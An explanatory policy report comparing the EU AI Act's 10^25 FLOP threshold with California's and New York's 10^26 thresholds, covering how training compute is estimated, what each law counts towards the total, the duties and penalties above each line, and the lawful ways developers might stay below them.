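# Training-compute thresholds in EU and US law: the gap between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and the scope for avoiding obligations

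## What is training compute, and why do AI laws use it to decide who has duties?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, thousands of chips process text, images or other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Several governments have written training-compute thresholds into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) carries "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and its developer then owes extra duties. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, the figure that a US presidential order introduced in 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, ending the figure's use at federal level. A developer whose model falls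 between the two figures can owe duties in Europe that it does not owe in the United States, and a developer near either figure has some reason to care which side its model falls on.

The unit in these laws is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The US thresholds also cover integer operations, which are the same kind of step on whole numbers, while the EU threshold mentions only floating-point ones. This difference has little effect for now because most AI training uses floating-point numbers. The legal thresholds are total numbers of operations, which are easy to confuse with the FLOP per second that chipmakers quote as a measure of speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare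 the total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to how fast the car goes.

Training happens in stages. During pre-training, usually the largest stage, the model learns general knowledge from a broad body of data. Post-training is later work on the same model, such as fine-tuning on narrower sets of examples, or reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and trains it towards those that scored well. Post-training used to add very little compute, but its share has started to grow. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, put the post-training share at about 20 percent for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

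Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, so two people can honestly report different totals for the same model. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out the test runs before it and the post-training after it.

### Estimating the total

Developers and outside researchers estimate the total in two ways, and the European Commission (2025) describes both in its guidelines on the AI Act's duties for model developers. The hardware method starts from the machines:

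C = N × H × L × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, L the length of the run in seconds, and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Erben and colleagues give realistic values for H, L and U. An Nvidia H100, the chip used to train many recent large models, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual number format. Most large runs last two to four months. Utilisation ranges from 20 to 60 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

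The architecture method ignores the machines and counts the work that the model itself requires:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words into which developers split text. *Estimation*, a method page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, derives the factor of six from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass works out how to change every parameter and takes about four more, for a total of six. The formula holds for "dense" language models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For those models, P should include only the parameters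 that each token uses.

Take an invented model. Its developer trains it on 2,500 chips of the H100 class for ten million seconds, or about 116 days, at 40 percent utilisation. The hardware method gives

2,500 × 10^15 × 10^7 × 0.4 = 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the same model has 170 billion parameters and has trained on ten trillion tokens. The architecture method gives

6 × (1.7 × 10^11) × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

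These inputs were chosen so that the two figures agree. For real models, comparing the figures is a useful check, and Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask developers for both, since a large gap suggests a wrong input or a false report. Their numbers for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B pass a rough version of this check. A total of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s at 40 percent utilisation implies a run of about 71 days, which is well within the usual range.

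The better method depends on the purpose. The hardware method works for any training technique, but it combines all the operations the chips performed, which is a problem if a law counts only some of them. It also misses work on machines that the developer does not control. Epoch AI prefers to count from the architecture where it can, because outsiders usually have to guess the chips' utilisation.

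The Commission's guidelines allow a developer's own estimate of training compute an error margin of 30 percent. Outside estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI considers the estimates in its database accurate to within a factor of 3 for models with good documentation, a factor of 10 for those in its "likely" category, and a factor of about 31 for those in its "speculative" category. GPT-4 is in the last category because its estimate rests on second-hand reporting. The EU and US thresholds are only a factor of 10 apart, so when a developer publishes nothing, an outside estimate may not show which thresholds a model has passed.

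### What a factor of ten means

Training the invented model with 10^26 operations instead of 10^25 would take 25,000 chips for the same 116 days, or the original 2,500 chips for more than three years. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, assumes a price of 1.80 dollars per H100-hour, which he calls optimistic. At that price, chip time costs about 12.5 million dollars for the smaller run and about 125 million for the larger one, not counting salaries or the experiments that precede a final run.

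Performance rises by fairly even steps each time compute multiplies by a given factor, so ten times the compute does not make a model ten times better. According to Heim, developers generally need about ten times the compute of the previous generation for a meaningful advance, which makes the gap between the two legal thresholds roughly one generation of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest developers would cross the gap in about 17 months.

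### Compute as a legal trigger

Lawmakers want to know before a model is released whether it deserves scrutiny. Compute is one of the few things a developer can state about a model that early, because using thousands of chips for months takes planning. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts that the model will pass a given compute threshold.

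Training compute is also easy to measure, because a developer already has every input to both formulas. By contrast, testing capabilities requires a finished model and a good test, and developers can tune a model to do well on the test. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms.

Most importantly, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Erben and colleagues point to data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute predicted text better, a pattern that researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws. But compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks much better than its performance on any one task, and a regulator may care most about a single task, such as helping with a biological weapon.

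The best-known weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that algorithms improve, so developers can train increasingly capable models while staying below it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^25 about 28 months later. The rate is uncertain, however. The 95 percent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the same reduction could take anywhere from 15 to 48 months.

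*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of this measured progress may result from growing compute. Its extrapolations attribute most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move from an older network design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes pay off more at larger scale. If that is right, a developer that kept its training runs small to avoid obligations would not get the full benefit of better algorithms. This evidence is an extrapolation, so it suggests only that the 28 months may be too short.

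Compute spent after pre-training also weakens the proxy. Heim estimated that post-training enhancements have the same effect as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, though he did not expect them to make up for several generations of scaling. Models now improve their answers by calculating for longer when a user asks a question, a stage called inference, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute regime attaches a duty to this extra computation. Even supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as an easy first filter before closer examination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state before it passed its law, took the same view and warned against using training compute alone.

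### Regulatory arbitrage and its four forms

Fixed thresholds invite regulatory arbitrage, the practice of lawfully arranging an activity so that a lighter rule or no rule applies to it. In debates about AI, the term usually refers to where development takes place. For example, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a warning from OpenAI that regulatory arbitrage would push development towards places with minimal oversight. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) takes a wider view, in which firms also respond to rules by reducing their formal exposure without reducing the impact of what they do, or by shifting functions from one organisation to another. Arbitrage around compute thresholds can take four distinct forms.

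A developer can stay under the threshold by using less compute for training. Heim considers this unattractive because using less compute makes the model less capable, and developers are already under enormous pressure not to waste compute. His argument weakens as substitutes for training compute improve. *Beyond Training* lists four such techniques from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

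A developer can also divide the training into portions that the law might count separately, while doing much the same amount of work overall. One company might pre-train a model and another continue training it. Or a developer might use a large model that it never sells to generate examples for training a smaller, commercial one, a technique known as distillation. Whether dividing the training avoids any obligations depends on which portions each law adds together.

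*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes two ways to move training elsewhere. A company can relocate its whole business to a place with lower standards, or it can stay put and send only the computing work abroad. Neither does much to avoid a law that applies based on where a company sells its model, regardless of where the chips are.

The fourth form is withholding the product. The developer trains at any scale it chooses and then offers the model late, in a reduced version, or not at all in the territory where the duties would apply. It gives up customers there but does not have to limit the model's capability.

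Training less and dividing the training both lower the compute counted toward the threshold, so where the threshold is set matters a great deal to developers considering them. Moving abroad or withholding the model removes its connection to the jurisdiction without changing the compute, so a developer could do either whatever the threshold. Companies also do all four for ordinary business reasons. They train small models because these are cheap to run, and build data centres abroad because electricity costs less there, so the conduct alone doesn't prove that a company is trying to avoid obligations.

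Concealment is not arbitrage, because a developer that reports a false total, hides a training run, or fails to notify a regulator when required has broken the law. Splitting one run among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees its full size, does not lower the model's total compute, so it avoids a threshold only if the developer also does not disclose that total. The Commission's 30 percent margin covers a developer whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is slightly over 10^25, but not one that believes the true figure and reports the lower one.

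## Where do EU and US rules draw their lines, and what happens above them?

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but its developer can contest that presumption. In California and New York, training with more than 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a regulated model, so a developer can dispute only how much compute was used. Unlike the EU, both states also reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

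### The EU's two levels of duties

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Basic duties apply to every general-purpose model. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" but contains no number. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of EU and US state rules by the think tank CSIS, puts the starting point at 10^23 FLOP, a figure from the Commission's guidelines. That threshold is low enough that Pistillo and colleagues count more than 200 models above it by 2024, up from two in 2017. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, reports that smaller or more efficient variants still count as general-purpose if the larger model behind them met the test.

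The basic duties are mostly paperwork. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists them as technical documentation, a copyright policy, and a published summary of the training content.

Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under *Article 51*, a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

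The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Compute is evidence of capability, but the legal test is what the model can do. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption, but its model still falls into the systemic-risk category if tests show high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can still designate it.

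### Notifying, contesting and designating

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers usually know the total compute in advance, so the deadline can fall before training has finished or even begun.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge reports that under the Commission's guidelines the argument has to concern the model's capabilities. If a provider uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a training run that goes badly, and the model does no better on standard tests than models trained with a tenth as much, the provider could submit those results. Arguing that compute is a poor measure of risk in general would not help, because the exception depends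 on the particular model. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the systemic-risk category if the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated.

The Commission can also act on models below 10^25. It may designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, set out in an annex to the Act and reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the types of input and output, and the training compute. Where the compute is unclear, the Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training. The Act's explanatory recitals, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describe this power as a complement to the threshold, for models equivalent to those above it.

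A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

Designation makes it harder to avoid obligations under the Act by keeping a model's training compute just below the threshold. It is slower than applying a threshold, because the Commission has to learn about the model, gather evidence and reach a decision, and the model may be in wide use by then. A developer that stays below 10^25 operations therefore gains time and may never be designated, but it is not exempt.

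Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't need a new act of the European Parliament. The official text as of 27 July 2026, which includes the EU's latest amendments to the Act, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

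### What the EU requires above 10^25

The Act adds four duties for systemic-risk models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces them. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
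- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are broad, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. A provider that follows the code can use it to show compliance until a formal European standard exists. One that does not must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The code is much more specific than the Act. CSIS reports that the code gives providers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the provider cannot find qualified experts.

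These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission, 2026) sets out its powers to demand information, require access to a model for testing, order measures to reduce risk, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission also says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code, and that its AI Office, which supervises these models, will continue to use informal "technical compliance dialogues" first. The formal process is still new, and draft rules on how the Commission will evaluate models and conduct fine proceedings were out for consultation in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

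Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider can be fined for failing to carry out the safety duties, and also for intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks for it. A provider that answers such a request with a false compute total therefore risks a fine even if it has met its other duties.

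### How 10^26 entered US law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was the first government instrument to use a training-compute threshold. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the order set the threshold at 10^23, because a specialised model could help with biological weapons after far less training. The Commission's guidelines happen to use the same figure, but to identify general-purpose models rather than potentially dangerous ones.

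Two Commerce Department rules then used the 10^26 figure. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring developers of models above that threshold to report regularly, but it never finalised the rule. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the executive order that month, and in May the department announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule.

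By then, State Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California, in February 2024. It originally set a threshold of 10^26 operations, with no cost condition. The version the legislature passed covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than 100 million dollars. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it also covered fine-tuned versions of such models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than 10 million dollars.

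A cost test of that kind weakens as chips get cheaper. Heim's chip price implies that a run of 10^26 operations would cost 125 million dollars, so the two conditions would have covered nearly the same models at first. If prices fell by more than a fifth, a run of exactly that size would no longer have been covered by the law, even though the model was the same.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

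### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has started training one and intends to pass the threshold. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. It has no procedure for showing that a model above the threshold is harmless, and it gives officials no power to designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model.

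Every frontier developer, whatever its income, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers.

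The law's heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, secures its unreleased models and handles risks from using models internally. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

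"Catastrophic risk" is much narrower than the EU's systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the EU code includes.

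The maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must also publish its report and disclose incidents, but the law sets no civil fine if it does not. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

The revenue test therefore matters almost as much as the compute threshold. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least 500 million dollars in revenue. That misstates the law's text, but it is close to right about who risks a fine. Because the test measures sales, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could pay for a 10^26 run and still not be a large frontier developer. The affiliate rule closes part of this gap by adding the revenue of any company that controls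 the developer, but it excludes the revenue of minority investors, however much they have invested.

The legislature loosened these terms late in the process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments raised the revenue test from 100 million to 500 million dollars, cut the maximum penalty from 10 million to one million, and removed both a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can act on them, so California's threshold is harder to change than the EU's.

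### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same 10^26 threshold and 500 million dollar revenue test as California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025) shows that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that spent more than 100 million dollars a year on compute. That version would also have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. CSIS adds that it had a separate tier for distilled models, with a compute-cost test of 5 million dollars. Hochul's amendments removed the ban and the distillation tier and brought the law close to California's.

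New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. In New York, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, naming their main owners, and pay a share of the programme's costs. Failing to file can cost 1,000 dollars a day. New York exempts universities doing academic research and has no whistleblower rules. Penalties under the RAISE Act reach one million dollars for a first violation and three million for each later one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

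Illinois approved its own bill, SB 315, in 2026. It has the same incident deadlines as California's law and also defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but CSIS reports that it requires outside evaluation of models. California and New York both considered that requirement and dropped it, so developers there only have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. Illinois is stricter on this point than the EU's AI Act, which lets providers choose between internal and external evaluation.

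The Trump administration opposes all of these state laws and in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of passing it | Rebuttable presumption; the Commission can also designate models below it | Fixed definition | Fixed definition |
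| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Main duties | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Transparency report and incident reporting for all; published risk framework and risk summaries for large developers | As California, plus a disclosure statement for large developers |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
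| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In effect | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The penalties differ more than the thresholds do. For a company with 10 billion dollars in turnover, the maximum fine is 300 million dollars in the EU and 1 million dollars per violation in California.

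### Why the figures differ

Both thresholds date from the last months of 2023, and both make sense when compared with GPT-4, then the best-known large model. Pistillo and colleagues cite a speculative estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put it at about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the US one.

The EU threshold covered the leading existing models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, while Biden's order covered none of them. Pistillo and colleagues explain that proposals for a threshold above every deployed system, such as 10^26 or 10^27, were aimed at future models that might pose catastrophic risks. When they wrote, no known model had passed 10^26. Under the order, developers were to tell the government about the next generation of models, while the EU was writing product rules for companies already selling models.

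The EU may have started closer to the US figure. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports from November and December 2023 suggesting that the negotiators first considered a threshold above 10^26 and then lowered it. CSIS describes Biden's order as a benchmark for the negotiators, who were working on the same problem at about the same time. The two accounts are consistent, but neither explains why the figure fell. The reduction is surprising because, according to CSIS, EU member governments were reluctant to impose any duties on the developers of the largest models.

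Legal design may partly explain the gap between the thresholds. A low threshold does less damage if a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can raise the figure later. A fixed definition allows neither, so lawmakers have a reason to set it high. This is an inference from the texts, and no negotiator's account confirms it.

California's reasons are easier to document because the legislature wrote them into SB 53. In the bill's findings, the legislature called for a law that tracks the frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may require further legislation. It chose to leave those models out for now, despite the objection in Newsom's veto message.

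No model had reached 10^26 operations in 2023, but by 2025 the largest developers were passing that figure. The Assembly committee's analysis repeats a projection that by 2026 some models would use about 100 times as much training compute as models did in 2023, which would put them well beyond 10^26. The same analysis gives OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. None of them is among the three models that, according to CSIS, Epoch AI placed above 10^26 as of May 2026. Epoch AI's list can miss models whose developers publish little, but if its estimates are roughly right, the law's definition of a frontier model excluded the committee's own examples.

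## What does each law count towards the total?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all count the main training run and most later training of the same model. They differ most clearly on synthetic data, the training examples that a developer produces by running an AI model. The EU usually counts the compute used to produce those examples, but the California and New York laws do not mention this compute.

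To keep the comparison simple, take one developer that trains a single model from scratch and does all the work itself.

In the EU, the binding article refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Two texts with less legal weight give the detail. Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, extends the total to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a general rule that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", then lists exceptions. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers,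 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

California and New York each address this in one sentence. Under California's SB 53, the total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, repeats the sentence almost word for word. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that New York's new definition follows California's, and Gluck treats the two as identical. Neither statute has an equivalent of the Commission's annex, so for most items a developer has to work out from that one sentence whether the compute counts.

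### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pre-training and fine-tuning count under all three laws. The Commission's annex includes any compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, which covers both.

Reinforcement learning appears by name only in the state laws. It still counts in the EU, because it updates parameters and is meant to make the model more capable. It is harder to determine how much of it counts, since it involves several kinds of computation. The model first generates attempts at a task. The attempts are then scored, either by a simple program that checks the answer or by a separate "reward model" that the developer has trained to judge quality. Finally, the training software updates the model's parameters.

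In the EU, the compute used to update the model counts. Under the general rule, so does the compute used to generate the attempts, because the model could not learn without them. The Commission makes an exception for training the reward model and for training value functions, which predict how well an attempt is likely to turn out. The annex does not address running a reward model to score attempts, but the exception covers only training, so running it probably counts under the general rule.

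The state laws refer to computing "for" reinforcement learning. That phrase is broad enough to cover the model's attempts, the scoring and perhaps even the training of the reward model, since the developer needs that model only for reinforcement learning. On this item, a US total could be higher than an EU total for the same work.

Training after release can also count towards the total. The European Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle, whether before or after release, and expects providers to monitor their compute throughout. Recital 111 might suggest a narrower count, because it refers to work "prior to deployment". On the Commission's view, a provider that releases a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps improving it with reinforcement learning could pass 10^25 months later. The same could happen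 at 10^26 under the state laws, which count "any subsequent" modification, with no end date.

### Synthetic data

All of the laws count the compute used to train on synthetic data, as part of pre-training or fine-tuning. They differ on whether they count the compute used to produce that data.

Generating training data with a model can take a lot of compute. If the model that writes the data is the same size as the model that learns from it, producing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. But developers often produce far more tokens than they keep. If a developer keeps one token in ten, producing the data takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, compared with six for training on it.

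The Commission counts all the compute used to generate synthetic training data towards the 10^25 threshold. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the annex requires it to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the best ten. For the 10^23 figure that helps to identify general-purpose models, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, so producing synthetic data does not push a small model over that figure.

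An important exception is that a provider need not count compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is publicly accessible, because such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This reasoning fits text collected from the web, where machine-written pages are mixed with human ones and nobody knows how much compute was used to generate them. But the exception as written also covers data that the developer made itself. A developer could generate a large data set, publish it, and argue that the compute no longer counts, even though it knows exactly how much it used. Publishing would give the data to competitors, so few developers would do this without good reason. The annex also does not specify whether the 90 discarded samples would still count if the developer published only the ten it kept.

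Under the state laws, there are reasonable arguments for and against counting the computing used to make synthetic data. A regulator who wanted to count it could argue that the words "shall include" list things that must be in the total without ruling out others, and that computing "for" a training run can naturally cover making the data for that run. In California, courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to track the frontier of AI research.

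A developer that wanted to exclude synthetic data would reply that every item on the list changes the model's parameters, while producing data does not. It could add that SB 53 does not use the phrase "synthetic data generation", although California passed it more than a year after the EU adopted the AI Act, which uses the phrase in a recital. The argument for counting synthetic data is weaker in New York, whose bill has the same definition but no clause on liberal interpretation.

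The narrow reading could make a model's legal status depend on what the developer calls its training. A developer might have its model write 100 solutions to each of a million maths problems, keep the correct ones and train on them. If the developer calls this reinforcement learning, the wording of the state laws covers it. A developer that calls it synthetic data followed by fine-tuning can argue that only the fine-tuning counts. That would be an odd result, because the computation is the same in both cases. In the EU the label makes no difference unless the developer publishes the data.

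A developer in California also doesn't have to tell anyone which reading it chose. In the EU, a provider that notifies the Commission must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how it arrived at the figure. The transparency reports that California and New York require do not have to state a model's training compute. But New York also requires a disclosure statement from large developers, and the state office that administers the law can decide what information goes into it.

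That office could settle the question for New York, because the RAISE Act allows it to adopt implementing rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Counting synthetic data does poorly on all three criteria, since a developer may decide to produce more data halfway through a project and outsiders cannot see how much it discarded. The department must also consider similar thresholds in international standards, which could favour a broader count if those standards follow the EU.

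### Abandoned runs, experiments and evaluations

Developers spend a lot of compute on work that never reaches the final model, including failed training runs. The Commission excludes from the total any compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are exploratory research that leads to better training techniques, and failed experiments in producing synthetic data, where the developer discards the results.

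The annex does not mention abandoned pre-training runs, but this exception probably covers them if nothing from the run survives. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP on a run, discovers a fault, deletes the parameters and starts again with a run of 8 × 10^24. The engineers may have learned from the failed run, but it contributed nothing directly to the model. The total would be 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

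If the developer starts the new run from the faulty run's parameters, the total becomes 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the presumption of systemic risk applies. This is because the guidelines require a provider to count the compute behind any existing parameters that it builds into a model. When a run crashes partway through, training resumes from the last saved copy, so the work up to that copy counts and the work lost after it probably does not.

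The state laws probably lead to similar results. "The original training run" most naturally means the run that produced the model, including any interruptions. An abandoned run can still make a company a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold.

Failed experiments are harder to distinguish from discarded samples. If a developer tries three ways of producing synthetic data and uses only the output of the third, the other two look like failed experiments, whose compute does not count in the EU. If it pools the output of all three and selects the best examples, the compute used for all three counts. The total compute may be the same in both cases, so how much of it counts would depend on the developer's records of how it selected the data.

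Evaluations do not count towards the EU total if they are "purely diagnostic", and the Commission gives red-teaming (adversarial testing) as an example. If a developer turns the results of red-teaming into training examples, the work is no longer purely diagnostic, so the compute that produced those examples would seem to count. The state laws do not mention evaluations, but testing a finished model is hard to describe as computing for a training run.

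### Merged models and number formats

Some developers merge several models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. Merging takes almost no compute, so the merged model's total depends mainly on whether the compute used to train each original model counts towards it.

In the EU, a merged model's total includes the compute used to train the models it combines. If a developer averages two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the result has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 and passes the threshold, although neither original did. If the developer instead merges two variants of one model, with 6 × 10^24 of shared pre-training and 1 × 10^24 of fine-tuning for each variant, the sensible total is 8 × 10^24, which counts the shared pre-training once. The guidelines contain no worked example of this second case.

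Under the state laws, merging two models could be a "material modification", and the total must include the computing used for such modifications. A developer could argue that this covers only the trivial arithmetic of merging, not the earlier training of the second model. A court might reject that argument because it would let the developer count only one of two large training runs, but the statutes do not directly address the question.

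The choice of number format matters less. The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, and the annex requires providers to count all of them equally, "independently of floating-point precision". Shorter formats, which store numbers with fewer digits, are faster but less exact, so switching to one makes training cheaper without lowering the legal total. The format can still cause mistakes in the hardware method, because a chip performs more operations per second in shorter formats. A developer that trains in a shorter format but uses the chip's speed for a longer one will underestimate its total.

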